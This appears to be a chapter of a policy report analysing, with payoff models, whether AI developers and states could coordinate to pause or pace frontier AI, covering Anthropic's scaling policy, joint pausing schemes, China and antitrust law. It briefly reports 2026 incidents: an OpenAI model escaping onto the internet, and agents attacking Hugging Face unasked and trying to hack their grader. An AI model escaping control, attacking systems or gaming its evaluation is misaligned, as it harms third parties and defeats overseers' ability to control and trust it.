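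Domination may require a very large lead. A state with AI at level 30 might defeat a rival with AI at level 15, but not one with AI at level 29. A rival can also catch up by stealing a model or training its own on the leader's outputs, and it might resort to sabotage if it saw defeat coming. Military strength depends partly on how many weapons a country can manufacture, and progress in robotics has been slow. An intelligence explosion could create a large lead, but it would also make it more likely that no government stayed in control of the AI, and then neither state would win.

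*Against racing to AGI* does not claim that any of this is conclusive. But even a moderate change in what the loser receives can change the game. In the RAND example, if coming second were worth 80 instead of 40, the gain from accelerating past a careful rival would fall from 12 to 4, and a shared cost of 5 would then be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In the other model, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 halves the value of C at which a mutual pause becomes possible.

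Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their conclusion with a table of payoffs that starts as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the danger, and the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3 because winning may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still at least as good as holding back, because both give 3 if the rival holds back, and racing gives 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Trust can make a difference only if racing alone is worth less than 3, which is easy to defend because a country that races alone also risks a catastrophe.

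The two authors rely more on the claim that a country can influence whether its rival races. If the United States races because it expects China to, China may conclude that it must race too, making the prediction come true. They argued in 2025 that no real race was under way, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. They cite a study that found no good evidence that China was pursuing an AGI race. Abraham and colleagues also mention signs that China cares more about using AI widely than about building the most advanced models. This is stronger evidence about the Chinese government than Alibaba's investment plan, which shows what one company wants. But it is a weaker guide to how China would react to an American pause, because a government that sees no chance of winning now might join the race if the leader stopped.

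In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that winning would be decisive but draw the opposite conclusion from Aschenbrenner. They argue that the assumptions behind an American race, that the winner gains a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive, also make the race extremely dangerous. A state that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has a reason to go to war first. A race would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI and undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, which is the coordination game described here. In the terms of the RAND model, they add the danger of war to c while granting Aschenbrenner a very large A−B. Whether this produces a coordination game depends on which of the two grows faster, and nobody has measured either.

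### A trap or a disagreement

In both models, a race is always a trap because the two countries would be better off if both held back. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* describes the same trap, in which everyone might privately agree that racing to AGI without safety guarantees is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead.

However, the people building AI may think the risk is low enough to accept, in which case there is no trap. Neither model includes any benefit to countries from getting AI sooner, apart from the advantage of coming first. Suppose in the RAND example that acceleration by either side brings both countries earlier cures and economic growth worth 8 points. With a shared cost of 5, each now gets 73 if both accelerate and 70 if neither does. Both race because they prefer to, as the two developers did in the earlier example when the risk was low. The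 RAND report considers a negative value of c in its appendix, which has the same effect, and dismisses it as implausible. But a government that expects speed to do more good than harm believes that c is negative.

The answer partly depends on the length of the pause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Someone who accepts a 10% risk can consistently oppose a permanent ban, since the chance of success is still 90%. In the planner's example from earlier, with k = 0.3 and a 1% yearly loss from delay, the same person could want a pause of almost four years if everyone joined and research went well. With Bostrom's figure of 2.5% for the loss, they would want a pause of less than a year. Rivalry is what stops such a person from supporting a short pause, but they could oppose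 a ban even if every rival joined it.

If companies felt trapped in a race, they would probably ask governments to restrain all of them at once. There was little sign of this before 2026, which suggested that they did not want to go much slower. Amodei's call for slower progress that year suggests otherwise, although he also described stopping as undesirable. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what makes coordination so hard for company leaders. Four of the people apparently giving in to the pressure to race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Either their incentives to race are stronger than their fears, or they have hardly tried to coordinate.

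The race may shape what people believe about the risk. People with a great deal to gain from building AI have a motive not to look closely at the danger, just as people who campaign for a pause have a motive to play down the benefits. The people who push hardest for faster development also tend to be those who worry least, so a race could continue even if most of the people involved thought it unwise.

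In both models, governments act on the risk they perceive, not the true risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risk and benefits, and leave differing perceptions to future work. As in the two-developer example, a cautious country does better by racing if its rival thinks the danger is small. It will therefore race if it believes its rival thinks so, even if that belief is wrong. If both countries in the RAND example believe that c is 30 but each thinks the other believes it is 5, both accelerate. They could avoid this without learning anything new about AI if each learned what the other already thinks, and public statements by heads of government could help with that. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but draws no firm conclusion from it.

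Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the polls they cite covered only Americans. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. *The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), an essay about the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

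Aschenbrenner has another reason to doubt that rising concern would lead to a pause: he expects governments to take the danger seriously only once they see how powerful AI will be, and by then they will also see how much they could gain from it. In the RAND example, suppose a demonstration convinces both governments that AI matters five times as much as they had thought. The shared cost rises from 5 to 25, but the gain from accelerating past a careful rival rises from 12 to 60, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence that developers cannot control their systems would raise the cost but not the gain, whereas a government that sees only how capable the systems are may decide to race harder.

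## A company that promises to stop on its own

A company cannot make its rivals pause AI development, but it can announce in advance when it will pause its own. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged to pause training stronger models if the safeguards for them were not ready. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, citing how its rivals would probably behave.

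### The promise of 2023

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards in place before going further. If it didn't, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

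Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of such policies with the research organization METR, explained his reasoning in *We're Not Ready* (2023). At the time, he worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon. If it were up to him, he would have had the whole world pause immediately, including work on better chips and algorithms.

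But he feared, as Nora Belrose did, that a campaign for an immediate pause might produce only a partial one, and he could not tell whether a partial pause would help. A conditional promise to stop seemed easier to agree on. People who thought the danger was distant could agree to stop if it appeared, because they did not expect to have to stop. Once enough people accepted that some conditions would justify a pause, they could make the conditions stricter and governments could turn them into law.

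This plan needed tests that would show when the danger had arrived, and it needed other people to act on the results, but it did not need people to agree about the danger in advance. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the company had hoped the world would clearly see the dangers by the time models reached the higher levels, and that governments would then help with safeguards no company could manage alone.

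OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. But a company gives up much less by adopting a framework than by stopping, so adoption is weak evidence of whether these companies would pause.

The promise also had an exception from the start, which later widened, according to Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

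### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards. Stricter measures for future models, such as security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing them, became recommendations to the industry.

Anthropic described its reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic kept this explanation in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

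An appendix sets out what the company promises in relation to its competitors. It mainly concerns "highly capable" models, which could replace or greatly speed up top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
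| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor without strong safeguards is level or ahead | No promise to delay |

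Faced with the same model and the same dangers, Anthropic could therefore stop or continue depending only on its competitors. By this report's test, the promise now rests on coordination.

In principle, Anthropic's promise to stop already depended on its competitors, because of the exception. In practice, the change matters when Anthropic doesn't know what they are doing. Williams and Freund point out that the company used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Suppose two companies would each like to stop if the other did, but neither can see what the other is doing. Both stop if they follow the old rule, because neither has the evidence it needs to use the exception, but both continue if they follow the new one.

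### Which assumption changed

Anthropic stopped expecting others to act as the danger grew. It wrote that government action had been slow and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. It did not justify the change by saying that AI had turned out to be safer, and it still recommends the stricter safeguards to everyone.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gives a more complicated account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says he never favored getting responsible companies to slow down when others won't, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. He attributes the revision mainly to design flaws in the old policy.

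One flaw was that the tests were inconclusive. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Karnofsky expects this "grey zone" to last a long time. He thinks that if a company paused during it, others would probably accuse the company of crying wolf.

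Another flaw was how long a pause might have to last. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed hackers by then unless the company paused, potentially for years, or slowed down just as much. A company with a lead of a few months could not stop for that long and stay ahead. So the case against stopping alone also depends on a technical assumption about how long the safeguards take to build. If they took six weeks, the same company could pause without losing its lead, even if no rival joined.

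The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to find danger. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached the thresholds, because reaching them would have required a pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments. But they were becoming harder to make. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic ruled that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that such rulings required more subjective assessments than it would like. (Crossing that particular threshold would have required a written safety case, not a pause.)

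The old policy had a benefit that required no pause and doesn't depend on what rivals do. Fear of missing its own public standard pushed Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky hopes that public goals will have the same effect without the threat of a pause, though he calls this an open question.

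Critics objected that Anthropic had let people rely on the promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments from any lab worthless. This loss of trust matters for coordination because rivals who might stop together have to believe each other's promises.

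### Whether stopping alone would make things worse

Anthropic's argument assumes that rivals would continue if it stopped, and also that it reduces the danger from other developers by more than its own models add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other companies would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic stopped. If Anthropic continues, its models add 5 percentage points, but its research and example make the other companies safer. If this lowers their risk by 10 points, the total is 25% and Anthropic should continue. If it lowers their risk by only 3 points, the total is 32% and Anthropic should stop, even though its rivals would continue.

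Every company can argue that stopping on its own would achieve little. If five companies each run an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 23%. If one stops, the risk falls only to about 19%, although stopping together would remove all of it. Anthropic tries to limit this kind of reasoning. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must write a report describing its competitors' safeguards and its own efforts to get regulation. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second oversight body, must approve the report.

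Williams and Freund also think a costly pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. But they had doubted that the company would pause, and they came to view the new policy more favorably than they first had. Karnofsky accepts that stopping alone to sound the alarm could someday be the best option, but he doesn't want the company to commit to it in advance.

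In the two-developer example from the start of this report, a developer that unconditionally promises to stop can persuade its rival to stop too only if the risk is above 50% and the rival believes the promise. At a lower risk, the rival does better by racing alone.

A matching promise, to stop only if the rival does, works better because the rival can no longer race alone. At a risk of 40%, the rival gets 50 points if both stop and 42 if both race, so it stops. Matching works whenever the risk is above about 29%. But the developer that makes the promise would gain 10 points by breaking it once its rival had stopped, so the rival needs some reason to trust the promise.

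Version 3.0 contains a weak form of matching, in which Anthropic promises to be as safe as its competitors if all of them are safe. The promise does not apply if even one competitor is careless. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four will meet it only 41% of the time. Anthropic must also have strong evidence that all of them meet the standard, which competitors may not want to provide.

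Karnofsky doubts that even a well-designed promise would work at present. He says the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by one company as an opportunity. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would see it that way too, so this doesn't show whether these companies are in one. That depends on whether they would also refuse a pause that everyone joined. If they would refuse because they think the risk is low, no promise by Anthropic could persuade them to stop.

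### The training delays of 2026

Companies stopped some of their work in 2026 without an agreement. OpenAI delayed training in September after one of its models escaped onto the internet, and Anthropic put off its next pre-training run at the end of November.

OpenAI had reasons to stop that did not depend on its rivals. A model that escapes its restrictions can damage the company's own systems and expose it to lawsuits. Suppose a company would lose 50 points from an accident, and a month of repairs lowers the probability of one from 10% to 2%. The repairs save it 4 points on average, so it should stop for the month if it would lose less than that from the delay. It would lose more from the delay if it had a close rival, and might then skip the repairs.

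Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no accident forced it. It also came nine months after the company dropped its pledge. Anthropic had clarified in April that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. But a rival cannot plan around that freedom as it could around a promise.

The delay was also short, at six weeks. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need a year to catch up, about nine times as long, although other American companies may be much closer. The delay applied to pre-training, so Anthropic could keep improving and selling its existing models. In December 2026 the delay had not yet ended, and neither company had shown that it would stay stopped while a competitor overtook it.

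### Stopping from behind

A company that is losing has less to give up by stopping, so *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically* argues that the developer in second place should stop first. If it will lose anyway, it should prefer to lose to a rival that has time to make its system safe. Once the second-place developer has stopped, the leader can pause too without being overtaken by it.

The argument sets four conditions for the laggard:

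- It cannot catch up while both developers keep their current speeds.
- The leader would not otherwise slow down enough to be overtaken.
- The laggard would rather lose and survive than see AI take over, which depends on how the winner would treat it.
- Whoever first reaches a critical level of capability controls the world, so a strong second place is worth nothing extra.

The leader must in turn be able to see whether the laggard resumes, and be sure of staying ahead if both resume. It must also expect that no new method that appears during the pause will let the laggard catch up.

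A laggard with no chance of winning loses nothing by stopping, so even a small chance that the leader will respond by pausing makes stopping worthwhile. Most arguments for a pause need a much stronger assumption about how others will respond. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a related result for states. In its model, a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

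The result can fail even if the laggard has only a small chance of winning. Suppose the laggard values winning safely at 100 points, losing to a safe system at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. The risk of catastrophe is 40%, or 20% if the leader pauses, and the leader will pause only if the laggard does. If there is a 30% chance that the leader would pause in response, the laggard should stop only if its chance of winning by continuing is below about 7%. Few companies just behind the frontier are likely to think their chances are that low.

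With more than two developers, everyone except the leader has to stop, because the leader cannot slow down while any close rival is still racing. If Anthropic were ahead, Version 3.0 would give its competitors some reason to try this. Their stopping could give Anthropic a significant lead, which would commit it to delaying a highly capable model until it could show that the model was safe. Anthropic has not promised to stop first if it is behind.

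The person who proposed this argument mostly rejected it in May 2026. AI might not advance smoothly enough for developers to know who has already lost, and a short pause seemed far too short to solve alignment. The second doubt matters because, in the same numerical example, a laggard with even a 1% chance of winning would do better to keep racing if the leader's pause lowered the risk only from 40% to 38%.

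## Companies that propose to slow down together

A company that stops alone has to hope its rivals will follow. In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to propose that several companies slow down at once, with some way for each to check on the others.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already worked out a version of this idea in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once someone had investigated the danger and reduced it enough to meet agreed safety thresholds.

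This scheme needs tests that give clear results, and Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge did not give them in 2026. It also needs developers to stop when a rival's model fails, even if their own passed and they could use the time to get ahead. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that AGI labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this is not evidence that labs would pause.

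### June: Anthropic's conditional offer

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe three possible futures for AI systems that do AI research. Progress may stall, AI may do most of the work while people choose the direction, or AI may design its own successors without people. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to the second. They are least certain how anyone would solve alignment in the third, where small faults in today's models might grow as each model builds the next.

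They would therefore like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. Anthropic expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a matching promise like the one in the previous section, but a weak one, since the company says only what it expects to do.

The offer also has demanding conditions. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had complied. Somebody would have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark warn that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

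Anthropic's offer to slow down depends entirely on coordination. It doesn't apply if rivals keep going, however dangerous the technology is. Favaro and Clark say that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was ahead.

### July: a request for the means

The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is addressed to the US government. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on the letter the day it appeared, and by mid-September the letter had 1,386 signatures. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked only for help developing those tools, not for a slowdown.

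Someone who asks for a slowdown now has to believe that it is already needed and that enough rivals would join, but asking for tools to make one possible later only requires believing that both might be true one day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown gains 100 points if it is needed and rivals join, but loses 30 if they continue. If there is a 20% chance that they will join, slowing down now loses 4 points on average, even if the danger is certain. Now suppose that building the tools uses up one point, and that people use them only once rivals have agreed. With the same 20% chance of agreement, the tools are worth building as long as the chance of ever needing them is above 5%.

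Tools for checking on rivals would also make rivals more likely to join. The argument would still rest on an assumption about how governments would behave. If there is a 10% chance that a government would misuse the tools and do 100 points of harm, the tools are worth building only if a slowdown is more than 55% likely to be needed. Supporters of the letter and opponents who fear international tyranny could therefore agree about the technology and still disagree about the letter.

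The letter may have had some effect before anyone built anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence had few prominent signatories from leading developers. Each company therefore learned that someone who can influence its rival's choices had signed. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI's response that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

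### September: Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went further and said that companies must slow down, for two reasons. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The agents had also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

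Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Nora Belrose used this argument against the 2023 letter, but Amodei now uses it to support slowing down.

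In his version of pacing, outsiders confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe.

| Step | Who would act | What it assumes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators: outside experts get lasting, employee-like access and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments | Each company. Anthropic committed to this alone | Nothing, for Anthropic to begin. Rivals must do the same before anyone can check a joint limit |
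| Democratic coordination: common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with help from governments | American rivals keep to the limits, and China does not overtake them |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments, with authoritarian ones where possible | Authoritarian governments comply, and others can verify it |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would adopt the same kind of evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call. But Musk said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If withholding capabilities is what Musk would agree to, he and Amodei want different things.

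### When two firms would pace for profit

Amodei assumes that companies need some help from governments. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down together without that help. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a full stop) and 1 (racing), while safety advances at a fixed speed, g, also between 0 and 1. Both firms face a hazard whenever the leader's capability is ahead of safety, and the hazard may grow as the gap widens.

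A firm's profits grow at a rate of α times its own speed and shrink at a rate of β times its rival's speed. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, they advance at speed g, face no danger, and their profits grow at g(α−β). If both race, their profits grow at α−β, but only until a disaster. Racing together adds (1−g)(α−β) to the growth of profits, so both firms prefer to pace if the hazard of disaster is higher than this amount.

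Now suppose the rival races whatever happens. A firm that slows from full speed to g gets no slowdown from the rival in return, so it gives up (1−g)α of growth. That is worth doing only if the hazard is higher still. (If the hazard changes over time, Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

The table gives the cutoffs when α is 2 and β is 1.

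| Speed of safety research (g) | Only racing is an equilibrium | Racing and pacing both are | Racing by both firms is no longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Hazard below 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.6 | Above 1.6 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 0.9 | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

These rates are per unit of time, which can be any length. If the unit is ten years, the cutoffs for g = 0.5 are hazards of 5% and 10% a year, and the profits of two racing firms grow by about 10% a year. If profits grew ten times as fast, the cutoffs would be ten times as high. In a fast-growing market such as AI, the hazard must therefore be much higher before firms benefit from pacing.

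Racing and pacing are both equilibria over a range of width (1−g)β. If a rival's progress did not hurt a firm's profits, β would be zero, the range would disappear, and each firm could decide based on the hazard alone. As that harm grows, the range widens, and the outcome depends more on what the firms expect of each other.

In one example, the hazard is 0.9, g is 0.5, and one firm has a small lead and is level with safety. If both firms race, the leader can expect profits worth 0.3448 for every unit it now earns per unit of time. Suppose it instead slows to the speed of safety research and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing too and gets only 0.3396. But if the rival paces once they are level, the same formulas give the leader about 0.37. The technology and the firms' behavior until they draw level are the same in both cases, so whether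 the leader should slow down depends only on what its rival will do afterwards.

In the middle range, both firms can keep pacing without a contract or a regulator if each paces for as long as the other does and races forever once the other speeds up. When the firms start level in this example, pacing is worth 0.40 to each and racing about 0.345, so neither wants to provoke a race.

However, the firms may be unable to start a pause if capability is already well ahead of safety, because existing models remain dangerous until safety research catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would race rather than wait for safety if waiting carried more than about an 11% chance of disaster. Amodei's account of the summer of 2026 suggests that capability was already ahead, so an agreement may be harder to reach now than before.

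### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, and assume that a rival sees only deployed models. A firm could then race in secret for the whole delay. By the time its rival noticed and began racing, the firm would have a lead the rival could not close.

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay is. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last with any delay, because even a secret race is too dangerous. Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. The table applies their formula to the example with g = 0.5, a constant hazard and a unit of ten years.

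| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

If everything happened ten times as fast, the hazards would be ten times as high and the delays a tenth as long. In the first row, rivals would then have to see each other's new models within about a month.

This gives a company a selfish reason to let outsiders in. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could track internal progress and so shorten or remove the delay. Amodei's first step would then make his second easier, provided that rivals learn what the evaluators find. An evaluator who only confirms that a company follows its own safety rules would not tell a rival how fast the company is moving. Musk's suggestion to continue research while holding back releases would lengthen the delay and make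 pacing harder to sustain. Openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model however long or short the delay is.

### What the model leaves out

Several of the model's simplifications matter for whether real companies could do the same:

- It has two firms. With more, each would have to watch all the others, and one newcomer that always raced could end the arrangement.
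- Safety research advances at speed g whatever the firms do, so they never waste the time they gain.
- Both firms know the hazard and agree on it. As in the two-developer example, a firm that thinks the danger is small can draw a more cautious rival into a race.
- A disaster costs the firms only their future profits. In the example, two firms that race forever are certain to suffer one eventually, and they race anyway because distant profits count for little. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.
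- In the version with hidden models, a model is dangerous only after deployment. The OpenAI model that escaped in 2026 was internal.
- No firm can win outright. If the first to reach some level of capability took the whole market, secret racing would be more tempting.

Fudenberg and Koh show that "rivals will race anyway" is not always true, even of selfish firms. But nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for actual AI companies, so nobody knows which range those companies are in.

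### Whether the companies could simply stop

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections to the staff letter, including that the industry could in theory stop the work itself instead of asking the US government to stop it.

The signatories point to competitive pressure, and in the model they are right in the middle range of hazards, where a leader loses by slowing down alone. But the loss can be small. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the leader loses only about 1.5% of its value by slowing until its rival catches up. At a hazard of 0.6, it loses about 6%. A company that cared even a little about the harm from a disaster might accept such a loss, though the lead in this example is also very small. If the hazard were above the upper cutoff, a leader would gain by slowing for a while, even against a rival that always raced. Competitive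 pressure is therefore the weakest excuse for waiting when it comes from people who say the danger is extreme.

Anthropic has another reason to stay in front. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is then also racing to superintelligence and drawing others into that race. He also cites Amodei's admission that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not ahead. If so, Anthropic would lose some of its influence by slowing down, but not all of it.

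The companies can also prepare without waiting for a government. Schulman said he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily. Without slowing down first, a company can invite evaluators, publish its internal progress and say exactly what it would do if its rivals slowed down.

### Who gains from a slower race

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to go public. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he does not think the future of AI is inevitable. But he disputes that the industry should police itself, and that Amodei should have so much power over that decision.

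An agreement to slow down can be genuine even if the companies profit from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, pacing makes both firms better off by removing a danger that threatens them both. But a cartel that only wanted less competition would also profit from slowing down, so the companies' enthusiasm is not evidence of the danger, which outsiders have to judge separately.

The terms of an agreement to slow down matter more than the companies' motives for proposing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and a leader that chooses to pace has to let it. Amodei hopes for pacing without companies "sacrificing commercial advantage". If that meant freezing the companies' current ranking, those behind would have little reason to agree unless the danger was very high. A limit on capability that applied to everyone would at least let them catch up, but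 it would still favor the existing companies if only they could afford to comply.

### How much time China would allow

Critics also called the letter naive about China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the June proposal as an extremely complex arms control process. Amodei's second step avoids that difficulty for a time, because only companies in democratic countries need to take part. The AI Futures Project also suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

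The time this would gain depends on the American lead. Suppose American companies are one year of full-speed work ahead and slow to half speed, while China continues at full speed. China catches up after two years. By then the American companies have done work that would have taken them one year at full speed, so the slowdown has gained one year. If they chose a different speed, China would catch up on a different date, but the time gained would still equal the lead.

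Amodei wants an extra year or two. Estimates of the American lead range from about six months (Scher and colleagues) to about a year, so his second step alone would gain at most about a year, the low end of what he wants. To make it harder for China to catch up, he also supports limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures to stop others from training models on the outputs of American ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If these measures held China to three quarters of full speed, it would need four years to close a one-year lead, and the slowdown would gain two years.

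Amodei's plan therefore works only if China can't speed up, whether or not it agrees to slow down. Export controls may also make China less willing to take the third step, and Beijing reacted with hostility to his essay.

### Whether antitrust law would allow it

Even companies that trusted each other might not be allowed to agree on a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the problem under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them, and agreements to limit output are the standard example. A joint pause is in form an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

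Felstead compares several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. If each lab decides for itself, under public pressure, the legal risk is low because the labs have no agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal contract to pause, but one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's products. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would help make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

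Safety may not be an accepted defense in an antitrust case. A professional association of engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who do not have to follow federal enforcement policy.

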